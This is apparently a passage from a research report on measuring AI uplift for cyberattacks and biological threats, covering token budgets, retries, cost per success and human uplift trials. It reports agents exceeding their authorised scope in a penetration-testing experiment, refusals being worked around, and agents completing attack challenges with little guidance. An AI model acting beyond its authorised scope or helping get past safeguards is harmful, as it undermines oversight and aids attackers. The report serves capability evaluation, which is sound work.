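McFadyen and colleagues, mainly at AISI, also tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They gave the models much larger budgets than most evaluators do, condensed long histories, and allowed more than one answer. The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and the study's limit.

| Benchmark | Budget in common use | Study's limit | Average gain |
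|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

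AISI reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Evaluators of software agents often allow several million tokens already, so they capture most of that gain. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the small budget usually allowed. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

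METR (2026) has evidence that a larger token budget may do little even for software agents. In February, it measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It ran the model in Claude Code with 8 million tokens, then with 32 million. The preliminary estimate barely changed, although a doubling rule like AISI's would predict a clear gain from a fourfold increase.

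This was a side check on one model in one scaffold, which is not enough to draw conclusions about software in general. Raising the limit also makes no difference if an agent stops before reaching it. METR thought that telling the agents not to give up early might have helped moderately. A post by METR researchers, *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, describes a test in which agents had ten hours to train a small model but some stopped after two to four, even though longer runs tended to score better. However, AISI notes that on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

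MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that spending more on inference brought diminishing returns and eventually a plateau for models from every release period it examined. It also estimated that a developer who spends a tenth as much on training has to spend about 25 times more on running the model to compensate. An attacker with an older or smaller model can therefore make up for some of the missing ability by spending much more on running it, though this is easier on some tasks than on others.

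### A low limit kept on purpose

A low token limit can be useful for comparing models over time. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks time horizons on its shorter cyber tasks. A model's time horizon here is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the limit, the best models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. AISI acknowledges that the resulting figures understate what the models can do.

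A low token limit greatly understates the time horizon of the most advanced models, which AISI estimates at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours in May 2026, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation beyond the suite's tasks. The limit also affects how fast models appear to be improving, because newer models make better use of large budgets. Among models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

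The token limit can also matter less as models improve. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, so adding harder tasks to the suite would have been more useful for testing that model than raising the budget.

### Repeated attempts

A person who can't afford a longer run, or whose agent gets stuck however long it runs, can start again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

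1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Reaching a 90% chance takes 22 attempts.

This calculation can be badly wrong if p is an average over different tasks. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine also has a 10% success rate, but giving it ten attempts at each task doesn't increase the number it solves. Attempts at a single task can also fail together, because copies of the same model tend to have the same weaknesses. Evaluators should therefore repeat each task and count how many the model solves at least once, instead of putting a benchmark's average into the formula.

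Even when attempts are independent, a few runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate p. One success in ten attempts gives a 95% confidence interval for p of about 0.3% to 45%. The chance of at least one success in ten further attempts could then be anywhere from about 3% to nearly 100%.

The person must also be able to recognise a success. This is easy in a CTF, but a novice with ten plausible laboratory plans may not know which one would work. McFadyen and colleagues found that models that could resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam gained 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they weren't.

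Several short attempts are not a substitute for one long one. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten runs, the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. But on the software and mathematics benchmarks it rose by only 3 to 6 points, and only when the total budget was large enough for each short run to make progress. Some of the newest models did worse when the budget was divided. AISI reported in July that no model it had tested completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so ten runs of 10 million would probably all have failed, while a single run of 100 million might have succeeded.

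Whether an attacker can retry depends on the target. Someone searching for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program can try thousands of times without the victim noticing. A criminal who doesn't care which company they hit can move on to another after each failure. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* adds that failed cyberattacks often leave the target unchanged and that attackers are hard to identify. A 1% success rate may be enough for attackers who can keep retrying.

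An attacker targeting one well-guarded system may have only one chance, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders, who may then close off the route or trace the intruder. Irregular accepts that in such cases the probability of success in a small number of attempts matters more than the price of trying again. Evaluators should report the success rate for a single attempt and for several, so that readers can use whichever fits the attacker.

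### Cost per success

Irregular proposes using the expected cost per success, which evaluators calculate by dividing the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. If attempts are independent and always cost the same, this equals the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success.

In one of Irregular's challenges, which involved the misuse of a cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, for an expected cost of $224 per success. In a harder challenge, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat challenges with such costs per success as practically solved.

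That conclusion is reasonable for an attacker who can retry freely, but the price is an average, so spending that amount doesn't guarantee success. An attacker who spent $224 on the cryptography challenge could afford about 59 runs and would have a 64% chance of success. The estimate can also be unreliable when it is based on few successes. If a model succeeded only once in 60 runs, a second success in those runs would have halved the estimated cost.

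AISI and Irregular suggest using cost per success to choose a limit. With a very small budget, the agent almost never succeeds, so each success is expensive. As the budget grows, successes become more common and the cost of each one falls. Beyond some point the cost rises again, because the extra money goes mostly to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. Cost per success followed this pattern in their tests on difficult challenges. An evaluator can calculate it at several limits to find where it is lowest.

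The token limit with the lowest cost per success isn't always the most informative one. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of runs at an average of $4 per run with one limit, and in 30% of runs at an average of $15 with a higher limit. A success costs $40 in the first case and $50 in the second. An attacker with unlimited retries would choose the lower limit, but one with a single chance would pay for the higher one. An evaluator looking for the best achievable performance should also test limits above the cheapest one, since some tasks may be solvable only with much larger budgets.

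If the model never succeeds, the cost per success has no finite value. Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up, because failure after $10,000 of attempts is much better evidence that the model can't do the task than failure after $2. It also recommends reporting token counts alongside prices, since a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year.

### What counts as a token

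Token counts also depend on whether evaluators include repeated text. The scaffold resends its record at every turn, so the model processes the same text many times. If the record grows by 2,000 tokens a turn and the scaffold never condenses it, the record contains 200,000 tokens after 100 turns, but the model has processed about 10 million. An evaluator who counts everything the model processes would report a budget about 50 times larger than one who counts only new text.

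McFadyen and colleagues count everything the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning, but exclude any second model that grades the answers. A critic of AISI's test of the open-weight model Kimi K3 complained that the institute also counts text each time the model rereads it, and estimated that its 100 million tokens are comparable to about 5 million in other evaluations. No single ratio will fit every test, because the conversion depends on the length of the record and how often the scaffold condenses it. But the complaint is a good reason not to compare budgets by their headline numbers, and a limit of 100 million tokens may be less generous than it sounds.

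Counting re-read text the same as new text also overstates the cost of a run. The leading providers store text that a model has recently processed, which *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) describes as a way to reduce cost and delay. Two runs with the same token count can therefore cost very different amounts. Evaluators could avoid much of this confusion by reporting new text, re-read text and model output separately, along with the price.

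Many published results don't report any limit. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources of results on their seven benchmarks, including papers, company reports and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit, and 93% gave no turn or cost limit. More than half also omitted the number of independent attempts per task, so a reader can't tell whether a model with a 65% success rate had one attempt at each task or ten.

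## Cyber tests with people of different skill

Anyone can pay for a larger token budget, but it may take skill to ask a model for the right thing, notice its mistakes and act on its advice. Findings published in 2026 seem to conflict on how much a user's skill matters in a cyberattack. Novices appeared to gain more than technical people in a randomised trial, while the best teams gained the most speed in a large competition. Other tests suggest that an agent can now do much of the work with hardly any help from its user.

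### RAND's trial with chatbots

The AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting randomised controlled trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The trial's 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half of them had access to AI.

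Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains (series of linked challenges), which covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. People in the AI group used leading models of the time as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AI access made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, but such gains in the trial were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

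A trial of this size could easily miss a real gain of 18 points. Suppose novices made up half of the participants, and 30% of those without AI finished the easiest chain, compared with 48% of those with it. With about 39 novices in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to +39 points. Such a trial would detect a true gain of 18 points less than 40% of the time, and would need about 110 novices per group to detect it 80% of the time. On similar assumptions, the 13-point difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would have a margin of error of about 30 points, so the trial is only weak evidence that novices gain more.

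The harder chains are better evidence of what 2025 chatbots could do for non-experts. If one or two of the roughly 78 people with AI finished a hard chain, the true completion rate was probably below 10%. But when nearly everyone fails, we can't tell from the results whether AI helps novices or technical people more.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. The balance between the two matters because a criminal already determined to succeed would gain less from encouragement than a paid volunteer would, but could gain just as much from the basic skills.

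Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, while technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they exclude everyone who failed. AI may help some weaker participants finish slowly when they would otherwise have failed. That would lower the AI group's average speed, so this comparison can understate how much time AI saves a given person.

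Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift with safeguards on, and participants might have gained more without them.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then tried the same challenges with the coding agent Claude Code and newer models, Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model charges for all of them came to less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge and intervened only a little, to work around hung processes.

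Sperisen and colleagues conclude that complex attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. They think it is reasonable to assume that novices will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already.

*Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*, an article by the conference organiser Black Hat MEA, reports a similar change in tests by the security company Forescout. In Forescout's earlier tests, 55% of models failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit. All the 2026 models completed both research tasks, and half of them produced a simple exploit on their own. Forescout found that some public models could do this without elaborate prompting.

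RAND's two studies differ in both the models and the way people used them:

| | Person uses a chatbot | Agent does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2025 | RAND's trial, with recruited participants | Not tested by RAND |
| Models from 2026 | Not tested by RAND | RAND's retest, run by researchers |

Because two of the four combinations are missing, the studies can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from the agent. Better models probably account for some of it. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, tasks would have become about 2.4 times as long in the roughly six months between the releases of GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. The institute tested agents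 throughout, so this growth didn't come from a switch from chatbots to agents.

The operators also changed in the retest, when RAND's researchers, who had run the original trial and knew the challenges, used the agent themselves. Even if their prompts contained no cyber knowledge, they may have known better than a novice when to wait, when a process had hung and whether the agent had succeeded. The retest is strong evidence that the agent needed little technical guidance, but it didn't test whether novices could install and supervise it.

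One model also used progress that a different model had already made on the same system, so at least one run was faster and cheaper than it would have been on a fresh copy of the target. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a danger, because agents might attack a partly repaired system faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest. But it also makes the retest's speeds and costs less reliable estimates for a system that nobody has attacked before.

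### A trial that would separate the causes

A university competition offers some evidence on one of the missing combinations, 2025 models working as agents. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), Tang, Janis and colleagues from William & Mary and IBM Research studied a 24-hour capture-the-flag event with 17 new challenges. Human participants could use three Claude models through a chat assistant. The researchers also ran the same models in four agents.

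The best agent, a commercial product running Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges and would have come second among the human teams. It took about four hours and cost about $95. Claude Code solved 11 with the same model and eight with Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's trial. Agents could therefore solve many of these challenges before the 2026 models came out.

With Sonnet 4.5, the weakest agent solved 3 challenges and the strongest solved 12. The stronger agents could install tools and run commands freely, while the weaker ones had restrictive tools. When Tang and colleagues switched the agents to Haiku 3.5, a weaker model, none of them, including the strongest, solved more than 3.

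This comparison doesn't cleanly measure the effect of replacing a chatbot with an agent. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, each with its own budget, while the people worked in teams and had to divide their time. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to use a chatbot or supervise an agent.

A better trial would randomly assign novices to one of five groups. Four groups would each get one of the combinations in the table above, and the fifth would work without AI. Everyone would attempt RAND's harder chains on fresh copies of the target systems. Novices would install and supervise the agents without help from the researchers. Running the same trial with cybersecurity professionals would show whether expertise still helps when an agent does the work.

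All four AI groups would need similar safeguards, or differences in refusals could look like differences in ability. Open-weight models would make this easier, because researchers can keep running an older model after its developer has replaced it.

The trial could be small if the effect is as large as RAND's retest suggests. If none of ten novices with a chatbot finished a hard chain but five of ten with an agent did, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Establishing whether experts or novices gain more would require far more people, as the calculation for RAND's first trial shows.

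### How beginners and experts use a chat assistant

Tang and colleagues also studied how people worked with the chat assistant. Of the 95 competitors, 41 took part in the study, most of them undergraduates. The researchers surveyed them before and after the event and analysed 2,299 chat messages from 38 of them.

Before the competition, most participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but in practice they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. They also tended to run whatever the model suggested. They rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands, and the median time between a suggestion and their reply with the results was 23 seconds. Participants often did little more than pass commands and results between the model and the computer, which an agent's software can do faster.

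People with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. The assistant's answers contained errors more often for people with little AI experience (42%, against 17% for experts), and the less experienced group's chats contained 91% of the refusals and other safeguard errors. A test that gives novices a model with safeguards may therefore partly measure how well they can use a chatbot.

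Some participants with little security knowledge did well because they were good at using AI. Of those with low security expertise but high AI expertise, 64% got intermediate to high scores. Of those who lacked both kinds of expertise, 85% solved one challenge or none. Two of the three people with at least intermediate security expertise but little AI experience also solved one challenge or none.

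These results may overstate how far AI skill can replace security knowledge. Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by asking people how many security challenges they had solved with AI, so people who rated high on AI expertise had also practised solving security challenges. The groups were small, and the competition had no comparison group without AI. More capable or determined people may have used the assistant better, and perhaps they would have outscored the others without it too.

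The chats suggest why security knowledge still helped. Experts described what they had noticed, proposed explanations and supplied relevant results the model couldn't access. On hard challenges, people with less knowledge often gave too little information, then spent a long time pursuing a mistaken idea. Some of the lowest-scoring teams kept asking the model to solve the entire challenge, which worked only 13% of the time.

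One participant with no experience in any of the competition's subjects instead asked questions and used the answers to set the model new tasks. That person solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among people with no experience. Two novices with the same tools can evidently get very different results, so an evaluator who wants to represent novices needs to decide how much coaching and practice to allow.

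### Who gained most in a larger competition

Hack The Box, a company that runs cybersecurity training and competitions, compared teams with and without AI agents in November 2025. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* covers 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one of 36 challenges over 72 hours. People supervised the agents on the AI teams.

The company has drawn two rather different lessons from the event. Its announcement on Business Wire said that AI "levels the playing field", while its report says that the advantage "compounds with skill". Both statements have some support, because one fits the number of challenges that teams solved and the other fits their speed:

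| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

The best AI teams were about four times as fast as the best human-only teams, but their advantage in solving challenges was much smaller than that of AI teams in general. The top human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the top AI team solved 32.

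These groups are not really skill tiers, because Hack The Box sorted teams by their final ranking, which AI could have improved. A mediocre team with a good agent might count as elite. If the company ranked AI teams and human-only teams separately, the top 5% would be only six AI teams, compared with about 48 human-only teams.

Ratios also tend to be smaller for more skilled people. A team that already solves 60% of the challenges can't improve by more than a factor of 1.67. The choice of measure can change which challenges show the larger AI advantage. On the easiest challenges, AI teams solved 42.6% and human-only teams 19.1%, a gap of 23.5 percentage points. On challenges one level harder, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, so the gap fell to 14.2 points but the ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.4. RAND reported its gains in percentage points, so its results aren't directly comparable with Hack The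 Box's ratios.

The speed results also depend on the method. Hack The Box compared median times among teams that solved each challenge and found that AI teams were 43% faster overall. But Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average. Both comparisons leave out teams that failed, as RAND's did. If AI helped many weaker teams solve challenges slowly, their times would reduce AI's apparent speed advantage among all teams but not among the best.

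Most importantly, teams chose their own tools and whether to enter with an agent. An AI team had to set up an agent to compete, which may have discouraged people with little interest. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, and some may hardly have tried. Hack The Box also sells training, so it benefits if employers believe their staff need to learn both security and AI skills. The event is good evidence that strong teams with agents can be very fast, but it doesn't show how much an agent would speed up a given team.

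The company's 2026 competition has a similar limitation. Agent accounts appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams but only 16 of the next 75, according to figures in Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. Hack The Box acknowledges that this association does not prove that agents improved the teams' results. Strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents.

### Experienced testers with an agent

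A randomised experiment from China avoids the problem of teams choosing their own tools. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). The researchers paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair access to Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, while the other worked without AI.

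Participants spent eight hours attacking identical copies of a simulated company network. The task was open-ended, so they had to decide where to look and what counted as a useful discovery. Experts checked each finding and scored it by severity.

| | Without AI | With Claude Code | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
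| Runs with findings on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 1 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The sample was a quarter of the size of the one in RAND's trial, but the evidence of a gain is much stronger. This is because the effect was larger and scores capture partial progress that a pass-or-fail result would miss.

The agent alone scored higher than the average person using it, but didn't get beyond the outer part of the network. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and agents together made progress that neither could easily achieve alone. That is plausible, but one run of the agent alone is weak evidence for it. If the agent alone had the same 65% chance of reaching the internal network as the people using it, it would still fail in 35% of runs. The researchers would need to run the agent perhaps 20 times, as they did with people, to make a fair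 comparison.

Session records give some support to their explanation. Working alone, the agent stayed with one target and kept finding weaknesses there, while some testers told their agents to move on when progress stalled. When one tester's agent reported that it had tried every possible route, the tester asked it to search more widely, and it eventually reached the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

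Two people used almost the same number of tokens, about 500 million each, but one scored 12 and the other 135. The higher scorer intervened 83 times and the lower scorer 14 times. Across the group, people who intervened more tended to score higher. Their guidance may have helped, but success could also have led to some of the interventions, because a successful agent gives its user more decisions to make.

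The highest score in the experiment, 158, came from someone without AI, while the highest score with AI was 135. People without AI also made 11 serious findings that nobody in the AI group made. Of the 13 AI users who got into the internal network, 12 entered through the same weakness. Working with an agent may lead different users to similar approaches, and an expert's unusual idea can then be especially valuable.

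The experiment included no novices, and Yu and colleagues did not report the gains by level of experience. The results show that agents can help experienced people greatly, but not whether experienced people benefit more than beginners. The DeepSeek model was not one of the leading models of late 2026, so a stronger agent might have needed less guidance.

Fifteen of the 20 people with the AI agent took at least one action outside the authorised scope, compared with two of the 20 without it, which would be a problem in a real penetration test. Some people approved such actions, apparently without realising what they had approved. An attacker has no scope to respect, but an evaluator who gives agents to volunteers needs technical barriers, because human supervision doesn't reliably keep the agents within scope.

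### Whether autonomy explains the difference

The evidence only partly fits a simple explanation for the conflicting results, which is that chatbots help skilled users more and agents make skill unnecessary. RAND's novices may have gained more from chatbots than technical people did, and experienced testers gained a great deal from an agent.

Users differ in both their knowledge of security and their skill at using AI. In the university competition, a chatbot helped some people with little security knowledge, but mainly those who knew how to work with it. A chatbot can therefore make security knowledge matter less and skill with AI matter more. An agent reduces the need for both, since it plans its own work, runs the commands and reads the results.

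How much skill the user still needs depends on whether the agent can finish the task alone. The following success rates are invented to show how the same agent could narrow the gap between novices and experts on one task and widen it on another:

| Task | Novice: without agent → with agent | Expert: without agent → with agent | Expert's lead: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can usually finish it alone | 10% → 90% | 70% → 95% | 60 → 5 points |
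| The agent usually gets stuck | 0% → 5% | 10% → 50% | 10 → 45 points |

RAND's retest resembles the upper row, because the agent solved challenges that nearly all of the human participants had failed to solve. The university competition includes an example of the lower row. After the best agent failed five challenges, its developers tried them again with a person giving occasional guidance, and solved two. In one case, someone with relevant experience stopped the agent from wasting its budget on a technical obstacle and pointed it towards a different approach. Some of the gain may have come from having a second try rather than from human expertise.

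Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 85% thought humans should stay involved even if AI could do all of the technical work. Their most common reason was to control risk and keep the agent within its limits. A criminal would care much less about that, so the survey provides little evidence about whether attackers need expertise.

Tasks can move quickly from the lower row to the upper one. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the range that the two Astra models solved. An expert might have been decisive with the older model, but the newer models finished the test without one.

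A human user can lower the score below what the AI achieves alone, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found with novices in biology. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, people using Claude Code also scored lower on average than the agent alone, though that comparison rests on one run. An evaluator who tests only novices with a chatbot may therefore miss what the same novices could achieve by giving the whole task to an agent.

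Agents can already replace much of the technical expertise once needed to attack practice systems without active defenders. A real attacker may still need to obtain a model that won't refuse to help, choose a worthwhile target and avoid being noticed. None of these experiments tested people of different skill against a live security team. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests, though this would make the tests more expensive and the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

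## Biology tests with novices and experts

An agent can carry out a practice cyberattack from start to finish, and a program can check whether it obtained the flag. Biology has no equivalent test, because no program can run a written plan to see whether it works, and evaluators can't ethically try out a harmful one. Even if a model writes an excellent plan, someone with a laboratory, suitable materials and practical skill still has to carry it out. Some of that skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by watching and doing and can't easily write it down.

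Evaluators therefore rely on safe substitutes. They set knowledge questions and computer-based tasks, have experts grade written plans, or watch people do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. Laboratory trials are the most realistic, but they are slow and expensive, so there are few.

### The first trials, in 2024

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe an experiment at RAND with language models from summer 2023. Twelve three-person teams played non-state attackers planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. Teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Eight experts in biology and security then rated each plan's viability on a nine-point scale.

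Teams with a model averaged 3.30 points and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). But only four teams worked without a model, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8.

Results from three extra teams, all of which had access to a model, suggested that a team's members mattered more than its tools. Two of these teams knew little about biology or AI, and they came last and third from last among the 15 teams. The third was skilled at getting past refusals and came first, but mainly because its members read the scientific literature carefully. However, fewer experts marked its plan, and the plan did not go through a review that had lowered the other teams' scores.

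OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals instead of teams. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students with at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants researched answers to five questions in sessions of up to five hours, and graders marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

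On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes, though the company notes that the result would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. With about 25 people in each condition, the study could detect only very large effects. It is also poor evidence that experts gain more than students, because only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse.

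RAND concluded that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by non-state actors, while OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both conclusions may overstate the results. Neither study tested whether anyone could carry out a plan, and both used models that are now very old.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the Scale AI and SecureBio study in which models often beat the novices using them, tested models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using the models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience typically did one longer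 task each, with or without the models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

The models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This is good evidence of a substantial gain on these tasks, though only ten people answered the written questions, so a different ten might have gained noticeably more or less.

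These novices outscored experts on three tests, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The novices had ample time, so part of their lead may have come from working longer. The result doesn't show that they had acquired an expert's judgement.

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone. The novices may have contributed something of their own, but a few of them had found the exam's questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

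Models gave no advantage on one long design task, in which novices averaged 53% with them and 58% without. The researchers suspect that models could help much less because everyone had already been given the key scientific paper and didn't have to find it. Refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected this task, so that explanation is uncertain.

### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar models help novices with physical work. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks stood in for parts of a dual-use process, meaning one with both beneficial and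 harmful applications.

Active Site gave participants goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which supplies they needed. It randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Everyone first received four hours of general training in using AI. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

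The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was inconclusive largely because the tasks were harder than expected. Its designers had assumed that 19% of people without models and 40% of people with them would succeed, and a separate panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

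Models seem to have helped participants make partial progress, much as AI helped novices get started in RAND's cyber trial. The group with models was ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but these results are not independent, because someone who completes one step is more likely to reach the next. On the core task with the highest success rate, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (p = 0.059), and the group with models finished about six days sooner.

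Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models most likely provide a modest benefit, but the interval is also consistent with no benefit.

The participants' records suggest why the models didn't help more. On one task that needed precise technical answers, the models often gave wrong ones, and people with models requested the correct supplies no more often than people without models. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can demonstrate a physical technique. On the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did not do better.

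### Trials in developers' system cards

Developers publish some of their own trials in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) surveyed seven developers and found a human uplift trial only at Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

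Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar trial with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan, and graders counted how many of 18 critical errors it contained. Any one would make the plan fail.

| Who wrote the plan | Plans | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
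| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. However, the best plan written with Mythos Preview had two critical errors, and Anthropic had set its threshold for notable capability at an average of fewer than 1.8. The company adds that even experts would find a perfect plan difficult to carry out.

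Small differences in this table are weak evidence. Opus 4.6 users made more critical errors on average than users of the older Opus 4.5. Chance could explain that with ten people in each group, and the Opus 4.5 users may also have been helped by being able to spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. The agent's slight lead over the biologists comes from only five runs, but there is no sign that the biologists improved on what the model could write alone.

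In another test, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no control group, so the test shows whether any plan reached a danger threshold, not how much the model improved the plans.

The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 relies more on experts' judgement. Anthropic had specialists develop attack scenarios with the model, then rate how much it had helped on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating among biologists was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0, which suggests that the ratings depend heavily on who gives them.

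Anthropic also tested whether skill with AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge. It paired five biologists with people experienced in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to solve a defensive problem in agriculture. Two of the biologists specialized in the subject, and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans. With five teams and no control group, the result is suggestive at best. The study also compared specialists with other biologists who hold doctorates, so it provides little evidence about novices.

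### How results differ by format

The table shows average scores in the trials that report comparable figures with and without a model.

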